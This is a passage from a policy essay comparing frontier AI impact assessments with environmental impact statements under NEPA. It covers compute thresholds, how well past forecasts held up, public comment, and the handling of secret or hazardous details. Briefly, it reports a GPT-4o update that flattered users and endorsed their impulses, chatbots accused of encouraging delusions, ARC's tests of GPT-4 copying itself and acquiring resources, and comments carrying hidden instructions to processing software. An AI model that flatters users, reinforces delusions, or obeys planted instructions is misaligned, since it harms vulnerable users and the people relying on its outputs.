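| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk"; the European Commission can also designate models, partly by number of users | None | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of passing the line or learning that the model will pass it |
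| Executive Order 14409, White House | Classified level of cyber capability | None | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| FRONTIER Act, U.S. House of Representatives | More than 10^26 training operations | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | A safety framework within 90 days of becoming large, or a year after enactment if later; a disclosure after a substantial modification |

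The New York and Illinois disclosure statements cover who owns the company and whom to contact, so they work more like a registration than an assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). An earlier federal draft had a revenue threshold even for basic frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

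Legislators have mostly narrowed these triggers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the bill lost a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered. New York then replaced its computation-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes.

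Fixed thresholds go out of date, but the laws make them hard to change. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year from 2027, considering whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature would then have to act on those recommendations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of companies as an open question in carrying out SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce Department officials change the thresholds themselves, but only upwards. If better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train, those models could fall below a threshold that officials could not lower.

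### Splitting, exclusions and broad reviews under NEPA

Federal agencies have long had a reason to divide a large project into small ones that each seem harmless. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service had assessed a logging road in Idaho separately from the timber sales it would serve. A federal appeals court required the agency to consider them together, because the sales could not go ahead without the road and the road had no other justification. The Supreme Court has since given agencies more freedom to draw these boundaries, holding in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that its own project might encourage.

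An AI developer could split a major upgrade into a dozen monthly updates, none of them substantial. Adding the computation used in later training to the original training total prevents one form of this, but it does not cover new tools or more computation at run time. A better rule would compare each update with the last version the developer fully assessed, so that small changes could not accumulate unnoticed.

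Exclusions are still necessary, since fully assessing every bug fix would waste time. A computation threshold already crudely excludes all smaller models. NEPA's categorical exclusions have traditionally included a check for extraordinary circumstances, and an AI law could copy this by requiring a brief capability test of any small model that performs unusually well. New York instead exempts academic research at its accredited universities, regardless of the model's capabilities.

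NEPA also allows one broad review to cover many similar actions. Under the U.S. Code, an agency can rely on such a "programmatic" review for five years without redoing it, unless there are substantial new circumstances or information. A developer could assess a family of models once in the same way and write a short supplement for each version. Five years would be far too long for AI, though, and each supplement would need new test results to be useful.

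### From a training plan to a cheaper copy

Suppose a company had $2 billion in revenue last year and has spent $6 billion on AI over three years. It plans to train the 500-billion-parameter model described earlier on 30 trillion tokens. Pretraining will take 9 × 10^25 operations, and later training will bring the total to about 1.06 × 10^26. If the company intends to offer the model in Europe, it must notify the European Commission soon after it settles the plan, because it already knows that the model will pass 10^25. California and New York treat it as a large frontier developer once training starts. If it had planned only the pretraining and left later training undecided, it could have argued that it was still below the two states' compute threshold.

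The training run passes 10^26 operations during reinforcement learning, but no American law requires a new document at that point. Engineers then use the model internally, so the company's regular summaries to state officials now cover it. If the company volunteers the model for federal testing and it reaches the classified cyber threshold, the government may get access up to 30 days before trusted partners. When the first outside customers get access, the company must publish the transparency reports required by state law.

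Six months later, the company trains a new model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations, so the small model falls below every American computation threshold even if it is nearly as capable as the large one. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $4 million, just below New York's abandoned $5 million threshold for distilled models.

In Europe, whether the model crosses the threshold depends on how its training data was produced. Under the AI Act's recitals, computation used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the total. If the large model generated 10 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, that took another 10^25 operations. This brings the total to 1.27 × 10^25, above the European threshold.

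The company could have reached a similar result by removing parameters from the original model and retraining the rest. The state laws would probably treat this as modifying an existing model, so the original 1.06 × 10^26 operations would count toward the smaller model's total and the law would cover it. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the method would matter less because the company's spending would keep it regulated either way. But if a small competitor trained its own copy on the large model's published answers, neither its spending nor its computation would trigger a review, and only a test of the copy's capabilities would reveal the danger.

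## How well impacts have been predicted

An environmental impact statement is largely a set of forecasts, and researchers have checked such forecasts against the outcomes of finished projects. People have published similar predictions about language models since 2019, so many of those can now be checked too.

### Audits of environmental impact statements

*Forecasts and environmental decisionmaking* (Culhane, Friesema and Beecher, 1987) is the best-known American audit. The researchers drew 150 impact statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then picked 29 for fieldwork, on projects including dams, highways, nuclear plants and housing developments. The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts, and the researchers tried to check 239 of them using agencies' records and 120 interviews (Culhane, in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management*,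 1987).

Most of the forecasts were too vague to check properly. Fewer than a quarter included a number, and only one of the 1,105 gave a numerical probability. A statement on an apartment complex in St. Paul, Minnesota, said the schools had "sufficient capacity" for the new pupils. Enrolment at the local school could have fallen or doubled without contradicting this. Culhane counted the result among 64 outcomes that fell within the range of a vague forecast.

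Another 65 outcomes were close to the forecast, and only 15 were plainly inconsistent with it. Most of the rest fell in between, for example because an effect was larger or smaller than expected. The interviews revealed three effects that no one had forecast and five more that the statements had badly understated. Culhane judged about a third of the forecasts tolerably accurate. Forecasts about controversial effects were the least accurate.

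Two of the failures show how a forecast can go wrong. The Army Corps of Engineers expected that deepening a harbour channel near Boston would bring in larger tankers, and justified the project by the savings. The Corps deepened the channel, but fewer large ships came because their main customer, a power station, closed at about the same time. In Virginia, a federal housing agency wrote that there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting a firing range beside a new suburb. But in April 1983, military police hit several houses and yards with a few dozen stray rounds.

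A British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), covered 865 predictions from 28 projects. Only 488 could be checked, and 79 percent of those, or 44 percent of all 865, were accurate or nearly so. In 1991, the Australian ecologist Ralf Buckley reviewed 181 statements and found their predictions less than 50 percent accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. His overall percentage may mix small errors in the size of an impact with complete failures, so it is hard to compare with the counts from the other two audits.

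Complete surprises were rare in the American and British audits; the British one found six. One reason is that agencies had built many roads and dams before and knew what usually happened. Another is that the statements covered almost everything. The 29 American ones mentioned 188 types of impact. A list that long is unlikely to omit an effect altogether, but it doesn't show decision makers which effects will be serious. Vague predictions also protect forecasters from being proved wrong. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, an association of environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, suggests that some practitioners play down uncertainty to look confident and avoid challenge.

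### Fake text, elections and persuasion

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a page of fairly coherent text, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists expected benefits, including writing assistants and more capable dialogue systems. It also lists misleading news, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing as likely misuses.

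The predictions about benefits were right. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated that by late 2024 language models had helped write about 18 percent of the text in consumer complaints about financial services and up to 24 percent in corporate press releases.

The misuse that OpenAI predicted for GPT-2 was slow to appear. OpenAI released the model in stages, ending with the full version in November 2019. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it expected more misuse as models became more reliable. Three months earlier, *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had correctly predicted that the problems with large models would grow. In 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described scams, fake job applications and covert influence campaigns that used OpenAI's models. OpenAI had identified the right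 misuses in 2019, but GPT-2 was too weak to be much use for them.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was more than 100 times larger. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020) repeated most of the list and added fraudulent academic essays. They also tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones, and the participants were right only 52 percent of the time. The prediction about essays was right. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 88 percent of undergraduates had used AI for assessed work, and 18 percent had put AI-generated text directly into it.

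*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a discussion of GPT-3 whose participants also expected essay writing to change. On misuse, they mostly asked questions, such as whether to worry more about commercial spam or state propaganda. That may have been the honest approach in 2021, but questions can't be checked against what happened later.

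The most prominent warning about disinformation came from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, published before that year's elections. It ranked misinformation and disinformation, including the AI-generated kind, as the most severe global risk of the next two years and warned that they could undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, later examined 78 political uses of AI from the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in half of them and thought the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Romania's Constitutional Court did annul a presidential election over an online influence campaign, but that campaign seems to have relied mainly on coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers.

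The warning was therefore wrong about AI in 2024. Precautions may have helped a little. OpenAI said ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the vote. But other image generators were freely available, so these refusals probably do not explain much of the result.

Later experiments show that the worry about persuasion had some basis. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But the effect depends heavily on the form of persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject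 came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21. Someone writing an impact statement could easily have assumed that hidden manipulation would be more powerful than open argument.

### Jobs and programmers' output

The best-known forecast about work is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues. They went through the tasks in each American occupation and called a task "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. They estimated that about 80 percent of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half. They did not predict when these time savings would happen, or whether employers would use them to produce more or to employ fewer people.

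Programming was among the skills linked to high exposure, and studies of programmers have since provided good evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the firm later reversed no larger a share of them than before. However, MIT Sloan (2026) reports that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

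Eloundou and colleagues were therefore right about programming tasks, but their work is much less useful as a forecast about jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1 percent. Both findings are compatible with *GPTs are GPTs*. A legislator deciding whether to pay for retraining could have used it to identify which occupations to watch, but not to predict what would happen to employment or pay in them.

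### What researchers wrote when a conference made them

In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its potential effects on society, both good and bad. This is the closest thing to a large trial of mandatory AI impact statements, although most of the papers were about research methods rather than products.

The conference gave little guidance, and it allowed researchers to write that they foresaw no consequences. Most submissions included a statement of about 100 words. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 statements from accepted papers. Some researchers gave detailed cases, such as the use of their method in parole decisions. Others named only benefits, or wrote that the impact depended entirely on how people used the work. The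 paper also cites a small survey in which most researchers had spent less than two hours on the statement.

Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 impact statements for *AI Ethics Statements* (2021). Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, summarize Ashurst's findings on their quality as "spotty at best". Few of the statements contain a prediction specific enough to score. In 2021 NeurIPS relaxed the requirement and moved the question into a checklist.

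A separate ethics review had more visible effects. Reviewers could flag a paper, and the organisers sent 13 of the flagged papers to ethics advisers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the researchers rewrote the impact section or removed problematic data. The review probably had more effect because someone read those papers critically and could reject them, whereas a weak impact statement alone could not get a paper rejected.

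Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3 at the same conference and discussed its effects over several pages. They had a particular model to test and policy specialists to work with. Most of the other researchers had neither, so the poor quality of the average statement is weak evidence of what a frontier developer could produce.

### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, reporting on tests and twelve kinds of risk. It included an unusually specific prediction that false statements could become more dangerous as models became more truthful, because users would learn to trust the models. Examples soon appeared in court. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed hundreds of cases in which people had relied on material invented by AI, often citations to rulings that do not exist.

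The card also reports tests of what GPT-4 could do at the time. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, found in preliminary experiments that the model was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without human help. Outside experts found it little better than existing tools at several steps of a cyberattack. Nothing since suggests that these findings were wrong about GPT-4, but they were not forecasts about its successors. The card is vaguer about economic effects. It predicts that GPT-4 will "over time" affect even jobs such as legal services.

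The table below scores a prediction as "early" if the effect arrived years after the forecaster first treated it as a practical concern.

| Forecast | Prediction | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Writing assistants and better dialogue systems | Both in wide use | Right |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing | Little sign in 2019, documented cases by 2025 | Early |
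| Brown and colleagues on GPT-3, 2020 | Fraudulent academic essays | Common among students by 2025 | Right |
| NeurIPS statements, 2020 | Mostly general benefits and risks | Rarely possible to compare with events | Too vague to score |
| GPT-4 system card, 2023 | False statements grow more dangerous as users' trust grows | Hundreds of court cases involving invented material | Right |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | About 80 percent of workers have some exposed tasks | Large rise in coding activity; mixed evidence on employment | Right on programming, too vague on jobs |
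| World Economic Forum, 2024 | Disinformation, including the AI-generated kind, could undermine elected governments | Little visible effect from AI in 2024 | Wrong |

The sample is small, and the choice of documents affects the score. The scoring also gives full marks to predictions that many people were making at the time.

### What the early documents missed

The largest apparent gap concerns people who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or whose delusions it encourages. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built strong protections for younger users, and the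 courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed heightened emotional attachment to it. With the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported that month, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures indicate how many people might be at risk, but they do not measure the harm ChatGPT caused, because many of these people would have been unwell or lonely without it.

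The GPT-2 announcement mentions dialogue systems only as a benefit. Brown and colleagues discussed GPT-3's effects under misuse, bias and energy, with nothing on attachment. The GPT-4 card comes closer, since it warns about overreliance, mainly meaning trust in wrong answers, and names encouragement of self-harm as a type of harmful output. None of its twelve headings is about attachment or delusion.

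But others had written about these effects. In the DeepMind paper *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger and colleagues (2021) warned that people might see a chatbot as human, rely on it too much and confide in it. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. A year later OpenAI included emotional reliance in its system card for GPT-4o, after testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model. The company therefore knew of the risk of attachment well before the lawsuits, but it probably underestimated the scale.

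Several other effects were missing or received little attention:

- **Programming.** The GPT-2 announcement does not mention computer code among the expected uses. Brown and colleagues mention code completion in passing, as one benefit among several.
- **Copyright.** Neither document discusses copyright as a social effect. OpenAI was aware of the issue, since it had argued in comments to the US Patent and Trademark Office that training on protected works is fair use.
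- **Electricity.** Brown and colleagues calculated that GPT-3 could generate 100 pages for about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents, and described this as surprisingly efficient. They did not estimate total demand. If a billion people each generated ten pages a day at that rate, the models would draw about 1.7 gigawatts around the clock, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces.

The measurement in the last example was sound, but it was for a single page of text, and the effect on power supplies depended on how many pages people would want.

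### Testing a model and predicting how people will respond

The predictions about language models that held up best were about what a model could write. A developer can test this before release, as Brown and colleagues did when they asked people to identify which articles GPT-3 had written. They also had the model complete short prompts such as "She was very" 800 times each, and found that it described women by their appearance more often than it did men and associated Islam with terrorism more than it did other religions. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could measure these biases, but whether they led to anyone being denied a job or a loan depended on what other people built with the model.

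A developer still has to think of the right test. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company launched the update because other measures looked good. The flattery was foreseeable, and a few hundred test conversations might have revealed it.

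Society's response is harder to test. A laboratory can establish that a model agrees with a user who claims to be receiving secret messages, but not how many such users there will be, how long they will talk to the model, or whether their families will notice. The Corps of Engineers had a similar problem at the harbour near Boston, where it could control the channel's depth but not the power station's plans.

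Experiments with volunteers can narrow the gap. The persuasion studies measured people's reactions directly, and a developer could run similar ones before a release. But eight weeks is a short time, and the participants' friends, employers and governments were not adapting to the same technology. Effects such as those on employment depend largely on that adaptation.

### Whether wrong forecasts are worth having

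Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that impact assessment can anticipate much. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published by openparliament.ca, Sandvig divided the harms of algorithms into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones and feared that the second group is "quite large". Many scandals involve results that nobody, including the developer, wanted. Sandvig allowed that an assessment might have made some developers more careful, but found it hard to imagine anyone predicting some of these results.

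The record on language models only partly supports the claim that harms are unforeseeable. The psychiatrist Østergaard described the possibility of chatbot-related delusions in a journal three years before the states sued. A developer's failure to foresee a harm does not make it unforeseeable. But hindsight makes this example look stronger than it is, because people published many warnings about AI in those years and the correct ones are easy to pick out now. In 2023 a reader would have had to choose between Østergaard's warning and the much more common one about election deepfakes, and most institutions prepared for the deepfakes.

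A forecast can also be useful when it is wrong. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were premature, but they led it to release the model in stages and work with outside researchers, which MIT Technology Review reported helped the company understand how the model might be misused. Culhane similarly defended environmental impact statements because he thought they had opened agencies' decisions to scrutiny by the public and other agencies, a benefit that had little to do with how many numbers the statements contained.

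Peter Duinker took a different position at the same conference, in a paper subtitled "Better Quantitative and Wrong than Qualitative and Untestable!". Culhane disagreed, arguing that the vague remark about school capacity in St. Paul was sensible. That is fair for a school with hundreds of empty places, where a precise forecast would have changed nothing. Duinker's view suits frontier models better, because their developers release new versions every few months and can use the errors in one forecast to improve the next. Suppose OpenAI had predicted in 2023 that no more than one user in 10,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania in any week. It would have had little basis for the number, but it would have had to start counting cases, and by its own later estimate it would have found seven in 10,000.

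## Public comment, trade secrets and dangerous details

Environmental review includes public comment so that outsiders can help correct a forecast before anyone acts on it. Public comment is harder to arrange for a frontier model because a candid assessment may contain trade secrets or details that would help someone build a weapon.

### What comment does

Under the traditional NEPA procedure, the public had at least 45 days to criticise a draft impact statement, as *Public Comment Periods and Federal Environmental Impact Statements* describes. The agency could answer a substantive point by changing its analysis or by explaining why it would not. Through this process, the Forest Service came to include the state's much higher estimate of deer losses in its final statement on the Sandy Butte resort.

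The comments and answers also become part of the record that a court reads if someone sues. People who don't raise an objection during the comment period can lose the right to raise it in court. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to consider an objection that an agency had neglected alternatives, because the challengers had not proposed any in their comments.

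Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, found that comments led to substantive changes in roughly three in five of 108 impact statements spanning 22 years. Agencies altered the alternatives under study in 78 cases and credited the public in 69 of them. They altered their plans for reducing harm in 45 cases and credited the public every time. They switched to a new preferred option much less often, in at most 21 of 104 cases. The study tested whether the process changes much, which critics doubt. Critics also call the process slow and costly.

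These figures rely on agencies' own accounts of their reasons, and an agency may credit public comment for a change it had already decided to make. Still, it is believable that comment mostly adjusts projects and seldom replaces them. For a frontier model, the equivalent adjustment would be a new safeguard, an extra test or a more gradual release. For example, a psychiatrist who read a draft assessment of a chatbot might have asked for a test of how it responds to delusions.

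Public comment would be hard to fit in before a release. A 45-day comment period is longer than the 30 days of early access that Executive Order 14409 allows the government, and the state laws let a developer publish its report on the day of deployment. For comments to influence a release, a legislature would have to require a draft report while the model was still in training or internal use.

Environmental law is moving away from public consultation. In July 2025 the Department of Agriculture dropped its duty to consult the public on NEPA's shorter environmental assessments. According to More Than Just Parks' *Writing the Public Out of Public Lands*, a critical commentary, the change took effect before the public could comment on it.

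### Commercial secrets and information hazards

Suppose a developer finds that its model raises beginners' success rate at one step of growing a dangerous virus from 10 to 35 percent. The draft assessment gives these figures, names the step, quotes the prompts that worked best, and describes the training data that probably taught the model the skill. A competitor would want the description of the data, an attacker would want the step and the prompts, and everyone else needs the figures.

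The description of the data is a trade secret. If it becomes public, the company loses money, but a legislature may decide that the public's interest in knowing justifies that loss. The company can also agree to publish it. The secret will probably be worth little in two years, when rivals have moved on, so the protection can expire. It is reasonable to require the company to identify each passage it wants to withhold and explain how a competitor would use it. A regulator should be able to read these passages in any case.

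The step and the prompts are an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. Publication would harm the public, so the developer's consent does not make it safe. Nobody can take the information back once it is published, and it may be just as dangerous in ten years. Deciding whether to publish requires a specialist in biology or computer security, and even officials should see the details only if their work requires it, because every copy can leak. Filing the complete document with several state regulators might be sensible for the training data but reckless for the details about the virus.

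Neither reason justifies withholding the figures, although publishing them may embarrass the company. An attacker could use them to choose which model to try, but that is a small risk compared with leaving hospitals, customers and legislators uninformed.

OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would let developers make "appropriate redactions to protect security, trade secrets, and proprietary information", without separating security reasons from commercial ones. Khan objects that these categories could cover almost anything. The same company would write its safety framework, report on its own compliance and choose what to leave out. The blueprint's annual audit would not solve this, because the auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, not whether the published report was complete.

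### A secret impact statement

American law already recognises assessments that the public may not read. In the late 1970s the US Navy built 48 earth-covered ammunition stores at West Loch on Oahu, Hawaii. They could hold nuclear weapons, but Navy rules forbade anyone to confirm or deny that they did. The Navy made a short assessment, found no significant effect and wrote no impact statement. Local campaigners sued in 1978, arguing that the Navy had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident so close to three air facilities and the effects of radiation on a populated area.

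A federal appeals court ordered the Navy to publish a "hypothetical" impact statement, which would examine the storage of nuclear weapons at West Loch without admitting that any were there. The Supreme Court reversed this order in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that Congress had made NEPA's duty to publish subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which exempts properly classified information. The Navy still had a separate duty to consider environmental effects. If it proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it had to write an impact statement for internal use, but could keep it secret.

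But nobody outside the Navy could find out whether it had. The Court held that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny" because a trial would expose the secret. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but stressed that the Navy still had to release whatever unclassified material it could separate. Under its own regulations, the military was to put classified material in annexes where feasible, so that the public could read the main document.

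*Catholic Action* is therefore a good precedent for requiring a secret assessment, but a poor guide to enforcing that requirement. A private developer has more reason than the Navy to do the assessment badly, because careful testing costs money and may delay a product. An AI statute that allowed secret assessments would have to name someone with access to them to confirm that each one exists and is adequate.

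### The unpublished federal framework

The main current dispute over secrecy is about the rules of the federal review. Executive Order 14409, which ordered the classified cyber test, also promised to protect developers' intellectual property, as WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The White House then finished a voluntary framework for the reviews by August 1, 2026, but did not publish it.

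Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under FOIA and sued on September 1. It complained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers got them first, with no oversight from Congress or the public. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked for the framework to be published. The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, as the AI critic Gary Marcus reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

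The administration then declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). It withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages and said it could not separate out anything fit for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the records, which lists the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that discusses legal authority, and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have a model before its release.

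The government relied on both national security and commercial confidentiality for those 28 messages because it had drawn the partners from companies' customer lists. An outsider cannot tell whether the secrecy mainly protects the country or the companies' business.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, makes a more useful distinction. In *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), he told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the test but none to hide how the programme works. Knowing who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company becomes a trusted partner would not help anyone attack a computer network. The seven pages may mix such rules with sensitive details, but Blackmun's solution to that problem was to move the details to an annex. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds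 by early November.

### Ways to keep part of an assessment secret

The simplest design is a public summary with a confidential full filing. The regulator reads both and checks that the summary is fair and the redactions are necessary. However, a regulator with few technical staff may file the full version away without checking it. Khan recommends filing the unredacted version so that someone can check it for completeness, and specifying in advance which fields a report must contain and in how much detail. With such a list, a reader can at least see that a required item is missing. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify their redactions but lets them decide what to redact.

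A law could instead have an official rule on redactions, as Khan also suggests for contested ones. Outsiders can hardly contest a passage they have never seen, so they would need something like the index in the Protect Democracy case, which describes each withheld record without revealing it. A developer would list every redaction, state its subject and label it as a commercial secret or a danger to the public. The official would read the hidden text and decide, and a judge could review the decision in private, as judges already can under FOIA. The official might become too cautious, since people will blame them for a leak but rarely notice an unnecessary redaction. A rule that unexplained redactions lapse after a fixed period would help with commercial secrets.

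A reviewer with a security clearance would probably have to check hazardous details. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that under the executive order the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. No outsider can catch a mistake. The article proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The order leaves some room for this, because officials may share assessments with researchers "as appropriate", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

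These centres could also check redactions, but because they work for the Defense Department, they are more independent of the companies than of the government. The public would have to trust them, which would be easier if they signed a short public statement on whether the summary matches the secret evidence and recorded any disagreement among themselves.

Another option is to invite public comment on the testing method rather than the model. The government would publish an outline of its proposed tests, including the dangers they cover, how they are scored and what results would cause concern, and take comments before using them. It would keep the actual questions secret so that developers could not train their models on them. This resembles scoping under NEPA, in which the public comments at the start on what a review should cover. One round of comment could serve dozens of models, so no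 release would have to wait for comments. Outsiders can check most of the method themselves, and a cleared reviewer would need to confirm only that the secret questions fit the published outline.

Khan adds a legal reason for this approach, which is that agencies normally have to give notice and take comments when they revise binding rules. Open consultation also makes it harder for the regulated companies to shape the tests in their own favour. But the public would not learn from consultation on the method that a particular model had done something strange.

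Delayed publication suits information that becomes harmless over time. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it in public, and an assessment could do the same for flaws that a model finds. A delay of that length offers little protection for dangerous biological details, because people's vulnerability to a biological agent can't be repaired in 90 days. Someone other than the developer, such as the official who rules on redactions, should have to approve any extension. A delayed report arrives too late to affect the release, but outsiders can still use it to compare the forecast with what happened.

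The virus assessment could combine several of these designs. The developer would publish the success rates at release and the description of its training data two years later. A cleared biologist would confirm that the step and the prompts were dangerous enough to withhold, and review them again every few years.

### Comments written by AI

Any agency that invites public comments now has to be prepared for a flood of them. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules to promote cleaner heating. The board had received more than 20,000 emailed comments opposing the rules, while most items before it attract fewer than ten comments. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* recounts a Los Angeles Times investigation which found that a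 consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, an advocacy software firm, to deliver the emails.

The district contacted about 175 of the apparent senders. Five replied, and three said they had written nothing, according to Planning Magazine. Three people are too few to show how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and the district told Government Technology that it could not reach a firm conclusion. It also has not established that AI wrote the comments. It is considering a system to verify that commenters are human.

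Verifying commenters' identities would stop comments from invented people, but not a campaign that writes letters for real ones. It could also deter an AI company's employees, who may know more than anyone else, from commenting anonymously on their employer's assessment. A better protection is for the agency to answer each distinct argument once, whether 20 people or 20,000 sent it, because comments are not votes. AI makes this harder because it can reword one argument in thousands of letters, and someone has to work out that they all make the same argument.

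AI can also help process public comments. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025) describes CommentNEPA, a tool from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. It summarises each letter, extracts the concerns with supporting quotations, sorts them by subject, and summarises each subject with references to the letters. It also checks that every quotation appears in the letter and stores all prompts and outputs so that a person can trace how it reached a result.

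The researchers ran the tool without human help on 1,616 letters from four past reviews and compared its results with those of the experts who had originally processed the letters. The experts had also selected about 74 percent of the sentences the tool quoted, but the tool found only 23 percent of the sentences they selected, partly because they often marked whole passages while it quoted only the most relevant lines. The tool's poor results in sorting are harder to excuse. It found only half of the subject labels the experts had assigned, and 38 percent of the labels it assigned matched theirs.

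Current models would probably do better. But missing a comment is a more serious error than keeping a redundant one, because an agency that fails to answer a substantive objection may lose in court. People would therefore need to read a random sample of the comments, including some the tool had marked as repetitive. They would also have to check for comments that contain hidden instructions to the software. If a developer had to process comments about its own model, it would be tempted to sort them with that model, in which case someone outside the company should draw the sample.

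## Publishing an assessment or needing approval

A finished assessment does not settle whether the developer may release the model. Legislators can choose among five rules, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Publish and proceed. The developer publishes its assessment and may release the model the same day, whatever the assessment shows. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois work like this, as does NEPA after *Robertson*.
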